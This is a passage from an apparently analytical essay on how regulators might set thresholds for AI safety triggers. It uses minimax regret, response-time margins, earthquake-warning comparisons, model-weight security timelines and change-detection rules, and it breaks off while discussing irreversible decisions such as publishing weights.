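*Regret* is the extra loss from a choice compared with the best choice the regulator could have made knowing the true base rate. If the regulator assumes 1% and the truth is 30%, it sets the threshold at 1.34 and misses a quarter of the dangerous models. The loss is 3.89 units per model, compared with 0.58 for the best choice, so the regret is about 3.3. Always imposing the safeguards would have lost only 0.70.

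If the regulator assumes a 30% chance of danger when the true chance is 1%, the loss is 0.70 instead of a possible 0.22, a regret of about 0.5. At a loss ratio of 50, a regulator unsure which of the two figures is right should lean towards the higher one.

The *minimax-regret* threshold minimises the largest possible regret. Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro explain the geometry in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (2007). The loss from a fixed threshold is a straight line in the base rate. The smallest achievable loss is a curve that bends downwards, and the line touches it only at the base rate for which the threshold is best. The regret is the gap between the line and the curve. It grows in both directions from that point, so it is largest at one end of the range of base rates. To minimise this largest regret, the regulator picks the threshold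 at which the regrets at the two ends are equal.

For a range of 1% to 30%, using the smallest losses of 0.217 and 0.577 at the two ends, the condition is

0.5*m* + 0.99*f* − 0.217 = 15*m* + 0.7*f* − 0.577

where *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The solution is a threshold of about 0.17, where *m* is 3.4% and *f* is 43%, and the regret at either end is about 0.23. This is the threshold that would be best for a base rate of 9.5%. A regulator who had simply guessed 10% would have done almost as well, with a largest regret of 0.24.

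The same calculation gives the divided committee a compromise. At a threshold of 0.17, each member loses 0.23 by their own beliefs, instead of the 3.3 or 0.5 they would lose if the other member set the threshold.

Dominitz and Manski use maximum regret for a harder problem, in which the estimated probabilities come from a faulty model. A threshold that is best when the model is right can be bad when the model is wrong, so they account for the model's faults when choosing the threshold. In their computations, people fall into four groups with different risks. Faulty models do badly if those risks can follow any pattern, but often come close to zero regret if the risk never falls from one group to the next and the planner chooses the threshold well. For AI tests, the equivalent assumption would be that a higher score never means less danger, which is far easier to defend than any particular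 probability.

### Rules for a range of probabilities

Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for people who can defend a range but no single figure.

The oldest is *minimax loss*, which picks the threshold with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Gilboa and Schmeidler trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 thought it generally reasonable when the experimenter does not know the prior distribution (the probabilities held before seeing the data). In the example, the worst-case loss is smallest at a threshold of −0.26, where 50 times the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, so the expected loss is 0.60 units per model whatever the base rate.

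Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from conditions on how a person ranks options, such as consistency and a liking for hedging between options with unknown odds. Anyone who satisfies the conditions behaves as if they had a set of possible priors and judged each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. This explains the choices people make with Ellsberg's urns, because a person who considers many mixtures possible judges a bet on red by the mixture with the fewest red balls and a bet on black by the one with the fewest black balls. The theorem does not specify which priors to include for a particular problem. It also applies only to people who accept the conditions, and someone who sees no reason to dislike unknown odds can reject them.

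Minimax regret, credited to Leonard Savage's 1954 book, can recommend the opposite of minimax loss. Suppose the regulator has no test, the loss ratio is 50, and the base rate is somewhere between 0% and 3%. Always imposing safeguards loses at most 1 unit per model on average, and never imposing them loses at most 1.5, so minimax loss favours safeguards. But the largest regret is 1 with safeguards and about 0.5 without them, so minimax regret favours not imposing them. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) proves a general result for this kind of choice, which amounts to imposing safeguards if the midpoint of the base-rate range is above the probability cut-off. Here the midpoint is 1.5%, below the cut-off of about 2%.

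Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise between averaging and planning for the worst case. The decision-maker guesses a prior from experience and minimises the average loss under it, but considers only options whose worst-case loss is within a set amount of the lowest achievable. This is equivalent to minimising a weighted mixture of the average and worst-case losses, with more weight on the worst case when the allowance is small. If the regulator's best guess is a 1% chance of danger, and they allow the worst-case loss over the range to double from 0.60 to 1.20, the threshold is 0.49.

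The table compares these choices for a base rate between 1% and 30%.

| How the regulator chooses | Threshold | Loss at 1% | Loss at 10% | Loss at 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume 1% | 1.34 | 0.22 | 1.36 | 3.89 | 3.31 |
| Assume 10% | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Assume 30% | −0.53 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Minimax loss | −0.26 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Minimax regret | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
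| Guess 1%, cap the worst loss at 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 1.20 | 0.62 |

Every method except assuming 1% keeps the loss within a fairly narrow range. For this test and these costs, avoiding a confidently low guess matters more than choosing the right rule.

### Whether the worst case always wins

The usual objection to worst-case rules is that the most alarming estimate determines the decision. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of a company planning a marketing campaign. If it prepares for the worst case, it may have to assume that it has no potential customers, and so never advertise. In AI policy, the worry is that one expert's alarming estimate could set the threshold for everyone.

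The objection holds for some ranges. If the experts' estimates run from 1% to 10%, minimax loss leads the regulator to act as if the base rate were known to be 10%, even if only one expert in a hundred believes it. But in the example, the worst case is a base rate of about 20% rather than 100%, because if nearly every model were dangerous, the regulator would fire the trigger almost every time and make few mistakes. So if the range already includes 20%, adding an expert who says 90% leaves the minimax-loss threshold at −0.26.

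Minimax regret is less pessimistic than minimax loss because it also counts what the regulator loses by overreacting. For the range of 1% to 10%, it gives a threshold of 0.60, compared with 0.14. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* instead narrows the range, putting bounds on the possible priors to limit the worst case. Hodges and Lehmann's cap lets the regulator act on the best guess as long as the possible loss stays tolerable.

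These replies shift the dispute to who sets the ends of the range, but that choice has a fairly small effect on the threshold here. Lowering the bottom of the range from 1% to 0.01% raises the minimax-regret threshold from 0.17 to 0.31, and raising the top from 30% to 60% lowers it from 0.17 to −0.13. Both changes are much smaller than the gap of nearly 1.9 points between the thresholds for 1% and 30%. The ends of the range would matter far more with a weak test.

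Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied under their essay that the policies should also help if the risk is high. A trigger that does some damage whenever it fires on a harmless model cannot fully satisfy both demands. If almost no models are dangerous, the best trigger almost never fires, and choosing the threshold for that case is the mistake with a regret of 3.3. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the probabilities. A regulator could express this burden of proof by giving false alarms more weight.

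### When the loss ratio is unknown too

For a single decision, a regulator who is unsure of both the loss ratio and the base rate can again use an average, but it must be the average of their product. Suppose the regulator thinks two cases are equally likely. In one, 1% of models are dangerous and the loss ratio is 10. In the other, 19% are dangerous and the loss ratio is 90. The averages are still 10% and 50, but the average product is 8.6 instead of 5, which lowers the best threshold from 0.14 to −0.13. If danger does more harm in the cases where it is more common, averaging the two figures separately sets the threshold too high.

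The same regret calculation works when the loss ratio is unknown. With a base rate of 10% and a loss ratio anywhere from 5 to 500, the minimax-regret threshold is −0.24, which is the best threshold for a ratio of about 108. Its largest regret is 0.33, compared with nearly 1.2 for a regulator who assumes a ratio of 50. Minimizing the largest possible loss instead gives a threshold of −1.01, the best one for a ratio of 500, and the trigger then fires on 84% of harmless models.

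*Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) notes that the shares of the two kinds of case must add up to one, while costs have no such constraint, so the method for an unknown base rate cannot be applied to unknown costs without changes. In the example, a regulator who knows nothing about the base rate can still use a threshold of −0.26, which catches 99% of dangerous models and fires at 60% of harmless ones. With a separation of 0.5, the false-alarm rate would be 94%, but the method would still give a threshold.

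A regulator who knows nothing about the loss ratio has no such fallback, because the loss from a miss has no upper limit. Under minimax loss, the highest ratio considered always determines the threshold, so the objection about the worst case is correct here. Minimax regret reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. Raising the highest ratio from 500 to 5,000 lowers the minimax-regret threshold from −0.24 to −0.99, and with no upper limit the trigger would always fire. A regulator can therefore set a trigger without knowing the base rate, but has to defend some upper limit on the harm from a miss.

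## How the time needed to respond moves the threshold

All the thresholds so far rest on the assumption that the response works as soon as the trigger fires, but many safeguards take months or years to put in place. A slow response makes a failure to trigger more harmful, and it also forces the regulator to decide earlier, when the evidence is weaker.

### Higher stakes and weaker evidence

Suppose a regulator tests a model every month and can impose safeguards within days. If the trigger fails to fire on a dangerous model, the next test may catch the mistake. If retesting corrects nine in ten of these misses in time, the average loss from a miss falls from 50 units to 5. But if safeguards take four months to impose and the danger is four months away, the next test comes too late, and the loss from a miss is the full 50 units.

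This lowers the best threshold from 1.29 to 0.14. The trigger now catches 97% of dangerous models instead of 76%, but it also fires on 44% of harmless ones instead of 10%. The regulator has moved along the same trade-off curve, accepting more false alarms because each hit is worth more.

A regulator that needs longer to respond has to decide on weaker evidence, which puts it on a worse curve. Suppose the average score of the models heading for danger rises by a quarter of a point a month as developers improve them, reaching 2 when the danger arrives, while the harmless models stay at an average of 0. A regulator whose safeguards work at once can wait until the averages are 2 points apart, but one whose safeguards take four months has to decide when they are only 1 point apart. At the same costs and base rate, the second regulator is in effect using the weaker test from earlier, so its best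 threshold is lower, at −1.21, and its false-alarm rate is 89% instead of 44%.

| Response time | Separation | Best threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.14 | 97% | 44% | 0.56 |
| 2 months | 1.5 | −0.39 | 97% | 65% | 0.73 |
| 4 months | 1 | −1.21 | 99% | 89% | 0.87 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | −3.18 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.90 |

Together, the two changes raise the false-alarm rate from 10% to 89%. Higher stakes account for about 35 percentage points of the rise and weaker evidence for about 45. A regulator who allows for the higher stakes but not the weaker evidence, and so keeps the threshold at 0.14, misses 20% of the dangerous models. The expected loss is then 1.38 units per model, more than if the policy triggered on every model.

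Weaker evidence can favour fewer alarms. If only 1% of models are dangerous, the best trigger fires less often when the response is slower, and the share of dangerous models it catches falls from 74% with an immediate response to 43% with a four-month one.

Forecasting can recover some of the lost information only if it uses something the current score leaves out. Mahmood and Tran (2026), in *React or Predict?*, studied wireless sensors that must warn an operator before a machine crosses a safety limit. In one simulated system, the future reading was a scaled-down version of the current one plus noise, and the sensor gave an early warning about 1% of the time whether it looked one step ahead or five. In a system that oscillated, looking five steps ahead instead of one raised the figure from 35% to 52%, because the direction of movement gave the sensor extra information. Unlike AI capabilities,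 these systems tend to return to a stable average, but a similar limit applies. Using a forecast that merely extrapolates a model's test score is equivalent to lowering the threshold on that score. A second indicator, such as how fast the scores are rising, could add information.

### The same trade-off in earthquake warnings

Earthquake warning systems detect a rupture and alert people before the strongest shaking reaches them. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) asked how accurate such a system could be if it had an earthquake's size and location the instant the rupture began. It would still make mistakes, because the shaking at any one place typically differs from the prediction by a factor of about two.

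One study simulated 10 million earthquakes across California for a user who would suffer damage when the ground accelerates at 20% of gravity. The system sent an alert whenever it expected at least that much shaking. Excluding the cases where it correctly sent no alert, 63% of outcomes were missed alerts and only 25% were correct alerts. Missed alerts were common because small and distant earthquakes are so numerous that the few that shake a place unexpectedly hard outnumber the big ones.

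Alerting only when the expected shaking reaches the damage level means waiting until damage is at least 50% likely. Under the formula for the probability cut-off, waiting that long is right only if a false alert is as bad as a missed one. Minson and colleagues found that users who can tolerate false alerts do best with a threshold far below the damage level, which produces many needless alerts but the fewest misses.

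A low threshold also gives people more time. According to the US Geological Survey, warning time depends most strongly on the level of shaking that sets off the alert. *Investigating the potential effectiveness of earthquake early warning across Europe* found that, for users who want alerts only for shaking of at least 10% of gravitational acceleration, fewer than 1% of sites had a positive median lead time. At nearly all sites, the typical alert would have come too late to help. But alerts that give longer warnings predict the severity of the shaking much less accurately, as *The tradeoffs inherent in earthquake early warning systems* (2018) describes.

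A needless earthquake alert usually makes people take cover for a few moments, while a needless AI safeguard can restrict use for months. The earthquake results therefore support setting an AI threshold below the danger level, but how far below depends on how much harm false alarms and missed dangers would do.

### A margin for growing capability

Karnofsky's "buffer" starts the response before tests show that a dangerous capability is present. If the capability grows at a steady rate, the size of the buffer follows from the response time. Let the capability double every *D* months and let the response take *T* months. Then *T* months before the capability reaches the danger level, it stands at

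2^(−*T*/*D*)

of that level, and this is where the trigger should fire.

| Response time | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35% | 55% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 9% |

If the indicator doubles every four months, increasing the response time from 6 to 12 months lowers the firing point by almost two thirds. The rule needs an indicator for which "half as capable" has a meaning, such as the length of task a model can complete. The percentage of correct answers on a quiz is unsuitable, because a model's score can go from 50% to nearly 100% while its practical ability grows by far more or far less than twofold.

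If the estimated doubling time is wrong, the lead time is wrong by the same proportion. Suppose a regulator needs six months to respond and expects the capability to double every seven months. It sets the trigger at 55% of the danger level. If the capability in fact doubles every four months, the alarm comes only 3.4 months before the danger, and the safeguards are more than two months late. If the regulator instead expects four months and the actual doubling time is seven, it sets the trigger at 35%, and the safeguards are ready 4.5 months before anyone needs them. Any delay in noticing that a model has crossed the threshold counts as part of the response time.

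Capability also keeps growing while the developer builds its safeguards. If the response takes six months and capability doubles every four, capability grows 2.8-fold before the safeguards work, so the developer has to design them for a considerably stronger model than the one that set off the trigger.

### When the timing is uncertain

The margin rule treats both dates as known. In practice, the regulator forecasts when the danger will arrive and estimates how long the response will take, and may be wrong about either. Suppose each month the safeguards are late causes a loss of *k*, and each month they are early causes a loss of *c*.

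Consider putting off the alarm by one more day. If an alarm today would still be in time, the delay saves a day's worth of *c*. If an alarm today would already be too late, the delay adds a day's worth of *k*. Writing *P* for the chance that an alarm today would be late, waiting is worthwhile as long as *c*(1 − *P*) is larger than *kP*. As the date of the danger approaches, *P* rises, and the regulator should fire the trigger when

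*P* = *c* / (*c* + *k*)

This is the probability cut-off 1/(1 + *R*) again, with *k*/*c* as the loss ratio.

Suppose the regulator expects the danger in 12 months, with a standard deviation of 3 months, and expects the response to take 6 months, with a standard deviation of 2. Both times follow bell curves, and errors in one are unrelated to errors in the other. The spare time (the time until the danger minus the response time) then averages 6 months, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6 months.

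If being a month late is 20 times as bad as being a month early, the trigger should fire when the chance of being late reaches 1/21, or 4.8%. An alarm today is late if the spare time is below zero. Zero is 1.66 standard deviations below the average spare time, so the chance of being late is also 4.8%, and the trigger should fire now.

A planner who subtracted the average response time from the average time until the danger arrives would wait until month 6. By then the chance of being late is 50%, and the expected cost is about 30*c*, compared with 7.5*c* for firing the trigger now. Nearly all the cost of waiting comes from the danger arriving sooner or the response taking longer than expected.

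| Cost of a month late, relative to a month early | Chance of being late at which to fire | Best time to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Month 6 |
| 5 times | 17% | Month 2.5 |
| 20 times | 4.8% | Now |
| 100 times | 1% | 2.4 months ago |

Reducing uncertainty about the response time also lets the regulator wait longer. If the developer could guarantee a response in exactly six months, the best time to trigger the policy would move from now to one month from now. Assuming that the danger's arrival and the response time are independent may be too optimistic, because a burst of progress that brings the danger forward could also overwhelm the people building safeguards. If early danger and slow responses have a correlation of 0.5, the best time to trigger the policy was 1.3 months ago.

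The danger may also never come, in which case no alarm is late. The same rule still applies, but with a smaller chance of being late. In the example, the best time to fire is month 1.3 if the danger is 50% likely to be real, and month 5.8 if it is 10% likely. Below 4.8%, the chance of being late never reaches the cut-off, so the trigger should not fire at all. These dates assume that the regulator learns nothing in the meantime.

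The harm from acting early can change from month to month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which compares rules for slowing AI development, measures the harm from a rule by how many months it delays each milestone. It cites an estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the response is a pause, starting a few months early could use up most of such a lead, and each month after that could do much more harm than the first ones. The regulator must also commit to a rule before it knows how productive safety research is, so it is especially hard to predict how long a response that depends on research will take.

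A cost of *k* for each month of delay suits a harm that accumulates. But when a thief copies a model's weights, most of the damage happens at once, so it makes little difference whether the safeguards were a week or a year late. If being late at all costs a fixed amount *K*, the regulator should fire the trigger when the monthly chance of running out of spare time, given that some is still left, exceeds *c*/*K*. In the example this chance is now about 2.9%, so firing now is right if a late response would cost more than about 34 months of unneeded safeguards.

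### How long real measures take

Most of the evidence on response times concerns protecting model weights from theft. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, set out five security levels. Security Level 5 (SL5) should withstand most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. It requires a developer to keep weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, inspect devices routinely and rely on very few outside suppliers. RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the work "may require years to implement". The roughly 30 experts it interviewed disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought Security Level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest ones.

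A year later, in the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were only finishing Level 2 or reaching Level 3. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of engineers and security specialists that prepares companies for the highest level. She thought the industry needed to complete a massive effort within one to two years and was probably already three years late. The group's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, aims for 2028 or 2029. It starts with the measures that nobody can add at short notice, such as building secure facilities and buying hardware. Security features in AI chips take years to develop, and a developer that approaches the manufacturer after the design is finished is too late to influence it.

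The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, likewise argues that the United States would be years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, even if its security depended on doing so tomorrow. These estimates are not independent, since the IFP essay comes from the people who defined the security levels for RAND, and all of these sources urge companies or governments to start work now. Nobody has completed such a project for a frontier AI company, so no one knows how long it takes. How quickly developers responded when their triggers fired is a separate question that mostly involves less demanding safeguards.

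The response time also depends on who has to respond. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) reports that a developer with about 30 employees told him it might have to stop all its other work and move everyone onto security to meet the proposed security requirements. Painter is policy director at METR, which advises companies on these commitments.

Legislation can take from days to years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020 within a week of receiving the bill, but by then the pandemic had reached Britain. If a capability doubles every four months, it grows nearly a thousandfold in the time the AI Act took to become law. No trigger could fire early enough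 to set off a legislative process of that length. A legislature that wants to use a trigger has to write it into a law passed in advance, as the AI Act does with its computation threshold.

### Late responses that still help

A late response can still prevent some of the harm. Securing the weights after a thief has copied one model protects the next one. Thiergart argues that even a late start on SL5 would make attacks much more expensive. She also thinks no containment could hold a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but strong containment could give people time to find something better.

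When safeguards can prevent only part of the harm, the loss ratio in the threshold formula falls. If they would now prevent only about a fifth of the harm, the loss from failing to fire is roughly 10 units instead of 50, because the rest of the harm will happen anyway. In the example with a separation of 2, this raises the best threshold from 0.14 to 0.95 and lowers the false-alarm rate from 44% to 17%. If the safeguards could no longer prevent any harm, no test score would justify them, and the regulator would need a faster response.

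A long response time lowers the threshold only while an early alarm can still make a difference. After that, the same safeguards justify fewer false alarms. Treating every late response as worthless is also a mistake, because it leads the regulator to give up measures that would still reduce the damage.

### Shortening the response in advance

Preparing early can shorten the response time without requiring the full safeguards. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach the highest security level within six months of choosing to do so, which requires them to begin work on facilities, hardware and staff training years earlier. Suppose this preparation cuts the response time from two years to six months. If the capability doubles every four months, the trigger can be set at 35% of the danger level instead of 1.6%.

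In the running example, if such preparation turns a four-month response into an immediate one, the regulator can wait until the separation is 2 instead of 1, and the expected loss falls from 0.87 to 0.56 units per model. The preparation is therefore worth up to 0.31 units for every model, including the harmless ones, which is nearly a third of the loss from one false alarm.

IFP argues that developing security tools without yet requiring companies to use them does not in itself slow AI progress. It can be expensive, though, and IFP estimates that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. This spending mainly affects budgets, while a false alarm that holds back a model also affects everyone who wanted to use it. RAND recommends that organisations that must reach several security levels within a few years identify the slowest measures and start them alongside the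 easier ones.

Some preparation takes little effort or money. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that governments should settle who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise, well before a model crosses a threshold. It reasons that governments can more easily define the abilities they would need across many possible futures than predict which future will occur. A government that has to choose the responsible agency after the alarm will take longer to respond.

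A government can also use two triggers, with a low threshold for less disruptive steps and a higher one for more disruptive steps. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that a project must report and those that would pause its development or deployment. Reporting gives officials time to prepare for a possible pause and triggers no restrictions, so a false alarm at that stage does little harm. The safety floor described in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* could serve as an intermediate step. It moves some computing power from customers to safety research without taking any from research on new capabilities. Customers lose some service, but if the extra research finds safeguards sooner, the response will take less time.

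According to Painter, publishing a commitment can prompt developers to start preparing. He has seen companies hire more security and safety staff once their leaders realised that missing safeguards could delay development. He expects developers to feel strong pressure to break their commitments if a dangerous capability arrives before the safeguards do, and faster security work makes that situation less likely.

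When a harm builds up slowly, policymakers can use the harm itself as the indicator. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes that labour-market policies respond to measured job losses and wage changes instead of forecasts of what AI will be able to do. This works if the disruption unfolds over years. Even then, governments have to build the support programmes in advance, or workers will go unprotected while officials design them.

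### Whether slow responses justify a permanent alarm

If a response takes long enough, this reasoning seems to justify keeping the alarm on all the time. In the running example, a six-month response already leads to a trigger that fires on 99.9% of harmless models. An objector can fairly say that such a trigger amounts to a permanent restriction, and that anyone could defend one by claiming that the response takes years.

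A long response time alone does not produce a permanent alarm. Mahmood and Tran note that in some settings a long enough forecast makes a sensor give the same output whatever it measures, but that output can be permanent silence as well as permanent alarm. In the AI example, the outcome depends on the base rate and the losses from misses and false alarms. With a base rate of 1%, a six-month response time makes the trigger almost never fire. Someone who wants a permanent alarm therefore still has to defend a high enough probability of danger and a high enough loss from a miss.

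*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* compares the interval between important capability changes with the time needed to respond to them. It points out that safeguards may still be adequate when this interval shortens, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, and developers can delay deployment until better controls are ready. Withholding a model takes effect almost at once, so where only a released model can cause the harm, the regulator can keep a high threshold for withholding it and build the slower safeguards in the meantime. This doesn't work against theft, because a thief can take an unreleased model's weights.

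Earthquake warnings also show that having little time to respond need not lead to constant alerts. Saunders, Minson and Baltay (2022), in *How low should we alert?*, looked for the best alert thresholds for the American warning system. The thresholds they chose gave the longest warnings and limited most unneeded alerts to places that would probably still feel some shaking.

The objection is strongest against measures that are both slow to build and costly to maintain, such as running a company permanently at SL5. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how much the strictest security measures would reduce productivity. For such measures, it helps to separate building a safeguard from switching it on. If building takes years and the likely harm is large enough, the developer should start building without waiting for a trigger, as in Kaivanto's red zone. Once the safeguard is built, switching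 it on takes much less time, so the regulator can attach the trigger to that step and set the threshold much closer to the danger.

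## Whether to fire now or wait for more evidence

A regulator can also wait for more evidence before deciding whether to fire a trigger. Whether waiting is wise depends on how much the evidence could improve the decision and what could go wrong in the meantime.

### What a test is worth

The *value of information* is how much the expected loss falls when you decide after seeing the evidence instead of before. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the calculation in a 1961 book on statistical decisions, and the engineer Ronald Howard developed it further in 1966.

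In the running example, where a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the test lowers the loss per model from 0.90 units to 0.56, so it is worth 0.34 units. A test with a separation of 1 is worth only 0.03.

A test is useful only if some result would change the decision. With a separation of 1, only 11% of harmless models score low enough for the regulator to drop the safeguards. The test is most useful when the base rate is near the probability cut-off of 2%, because the regulator is then undecided beforehand.

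| Base rate | Best choice without a test | Loss without a test | Value of a test with separation 2 | Value of a test with separation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never fire | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 2% | Always fire, by a hair | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 10% | Always fire | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 30% | Always fire | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.001 |

The regulator has to compare this value with the harm from delay. Suppose the base rate is 10%, so one model in ten is dangerous, and the model stays unrestricted during the test. Testing first is then worthwhile only if a dangerous model would do less than 3.4 units of harm in that time, or about 7% of the harm from a full miss. If the separation is 1, the limit is below 1%. If the harm would exceed the limit, the regulator should act without the test.

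The regulator could also keep the safeguards on during the test. Suppose the harm from a false alarm builds up evenly over a year and the test takes a month. Safeguards during that month add a loss of a twelfth of a unit for a harmless model, and the expected loss is 0.60 per model. The regulator gets most of the benefit of the test without leaving anyone exposed while it waits. This works for a response that is quick to switch on and easy to undo, such as delaying a release.

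### Repeated tests

Evaluators can test a developer's models many times as they improve. Four tests with a separation of 1 are as informative as one test with a separation of 2, because averaging four scores halves the spread. In the example, that raises the value of testing from 0.03 to 0.34. This only holds if the errors in the four tests are unrelated, and asking a model the same questions four times mostly repeats the same error.

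*Quickest change detection* is the theory of when to stop collecting readings and raise an alarm. A process runs normally until its readings shift at some unknown moment, and the observer wants to notice the shift soon without raising many false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the theory to factory quality control, where Walter Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm as soon as one measurement fell outside fixed limits. A simple AI trigger works the same way, comparing each new score with a threshold and ignoring the earlier ones.

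E. S. Page instead proposed the *cumulative sum* rule, or CUSUM. The observer adds the logarithm of each reading's likelihood ratio to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises the alarm when the total passes a limit. With a separation of 1, a reading of *x* adds *x* − 0.5 to the total.

Suppose a regulator wants at least 100 tests, on average, between false alarms. A Shewhart chart, which judges each test on its own, needs a threshold of 2.33. For a CUSUM, which keeps a running total across tests, a limit of 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, is enough. Five models in a row score 1.5, 0.2, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.9. No score reaches 2.33, so the Shewhart chart raises no alarm. The CUSUM adds each score minus 0.5 to its total, which goes from 1.0 to 0.7, 2.2, 3.5 and 4.9, so it raises an alarm at the fifth model. The Shewhart chart is still useful because,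 as *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) notes, it gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens.

Making false alarms rarer slows detection. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, explain that when false alarms are rare, the detection delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of the average time between them. For bell-curve scores, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 4.6/*d*′² tests to the delay. This is roughly one extra test when the separation *d*′ is 2, five when it is 1, and 18 when it is 0.5. A regulator that ran the weakest of these tests monthly would notice the danger about a year and a half later.

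Monitoring many developers makes this worse. If a government tracks 20 developers and each sets off a false alarm once every 1,000 months on average, the first false alarm will come after about 50 months. Restoring the 1,000-month average for the whole group requires a stricter limit for every developer, which delays each detection by about six tests at a separation of 1.

### Why the posterior probability decides

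In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev solved a version of this problem in which the danger has a fixed small chance of beginning in each period. The penalty is 1 unit for a false alarm and λ units for each period of unnoticed danger. He proved that the best rule is to raise the alarm when *p*, the probability that the danger has begun given the evidence so far, passes a fixed threshold.

Because the chance of danger beginning is the same in every period, the odds of what happens next are the same after any two histories that lead to the same *p*, so the decision can depend on *p* alone. Firing now has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, a straight line that reaches zero when danger is certain. Many plans can follow waiting, and the expected loss from each is also a straight line in *p*. The regulator picks the plan with the lowest expected loss at each value of *p*, and these lowest losses form a curve that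 bends downwards.

When *p* is near zero, waiting loses less than firing. When *p* is 1, firing loses nothing and waiting loses at least λ. Plotted against *p*, the loss from waiting is a curve that bends downwards and the loss from firing is a straight line, so the curve rises above the line only once. The regulator should wait when *p* is below that crossing point and fire when it is above.

This probability is never higher than 1/(1 + λ), because waiting one more period already loses λ*p* on average. If a month of unnoticed danger is as bad as five false alarms, the regulator should fire by the time *p* reaches 17%, and possibly much earlier. Halme and Koivunen add that, under some conditions, the same kind of threshold is best when an early alarm is worse the earlier it comes, as when an engineer replaces a machine part before it fails.

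Shiryaev's rule needs the probability that danger begins in each period, which nobody knows for AI. Gary Lorden (1971) avoided this requirement by judging a rule on its worst-case delay across all possible starting dates and runs of earlier readings. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts, he showed that Page's rule is nearly the best by this standard when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly the best. When Halme and Koivunen simulated both rules with equally rare false alarms, Page's had the shorter worst-case delay, but Shiryaev's detected the change faster when it came later.

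The rule changes if the harm from delay compounds. Vincent Poor showed that the observer should then add the same constant to the running total at every reading. If the harm from each further month of delay doubles every four months, the constant is 0.17 a month. Before the constant is added, a harmless model lowers the total by an average of 0.5 a month when the separation is 1, but by only 0.125 when it is 0.5. In the second case the constant exceeds the average decrease, so the total drifts upwards even if the model is harmless. The alarm will then sound at a roughly predictable time.

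These proofs assume a sudden change and known distributions of readings before and after it. AI capabilities grow gradually, and nobody has seen enough dangerous models to know how they score, so the rules are more useful for choosing the form of a trigger than for setting its exact threshold.

### A cheap alert before a costly response

In a two-stage trigger, crossing a low threshold on a quick test leads to a more thorough test, and only the thorough test can set off the costly response. Some AI developers pair an early alert with closer testing this way.

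Suppose 1% of models are dangerous and a miss is again as bad as 50 false alarms. The quick test has a separation of 1 and adds no loss. The thorough test has a separation of 2 and adds a loss of 0.2 units per model through staff time and delay. The errors in the two tests are unrelated, and the regulator combines the scores when it has both.

| Procedure | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Loss per model, including testing |
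|---|---|---|---|
| No test, never fire | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Quick test only | 43% | 12% | 0.40 |
| Both tests for every model | 79% | 8% | 0.38 |
| Thorough test only if the quick score is above 0.25 | 66% | 6% | 0.31 |

The two-stage trigger sends about 40% of models to the thorough test and gets nearly four fifths of the benefit of giving that test to every model. It catches more of the dangerous models than the quick test alone, with half the false alarms.

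At a base rate of 10%, the same arrangement saves less than 0.01 units per model compared with giving every model both tests. Danger is common enough that the regulator can seldom rely on a low score on the quick test, so almost every model needs the thorough test. A two-stage trigger therefore works best when danger is rare.

The thorough test also has to be fast. In the 1% example, if waiting for its result loses more than about 14 of the 50 units on each dangerous model it catches, the regulator does better to act on the quick test alone.

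### Decisions that nobody can undo

Waiting has extra value when one choice is irreversible. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing a harmless model gains 1 unit of benefit, publishing a dangerous one loses 50, and 1% of such models are dangerous. Publishing now gains 0.49 units on average, so it looks worthwhile.

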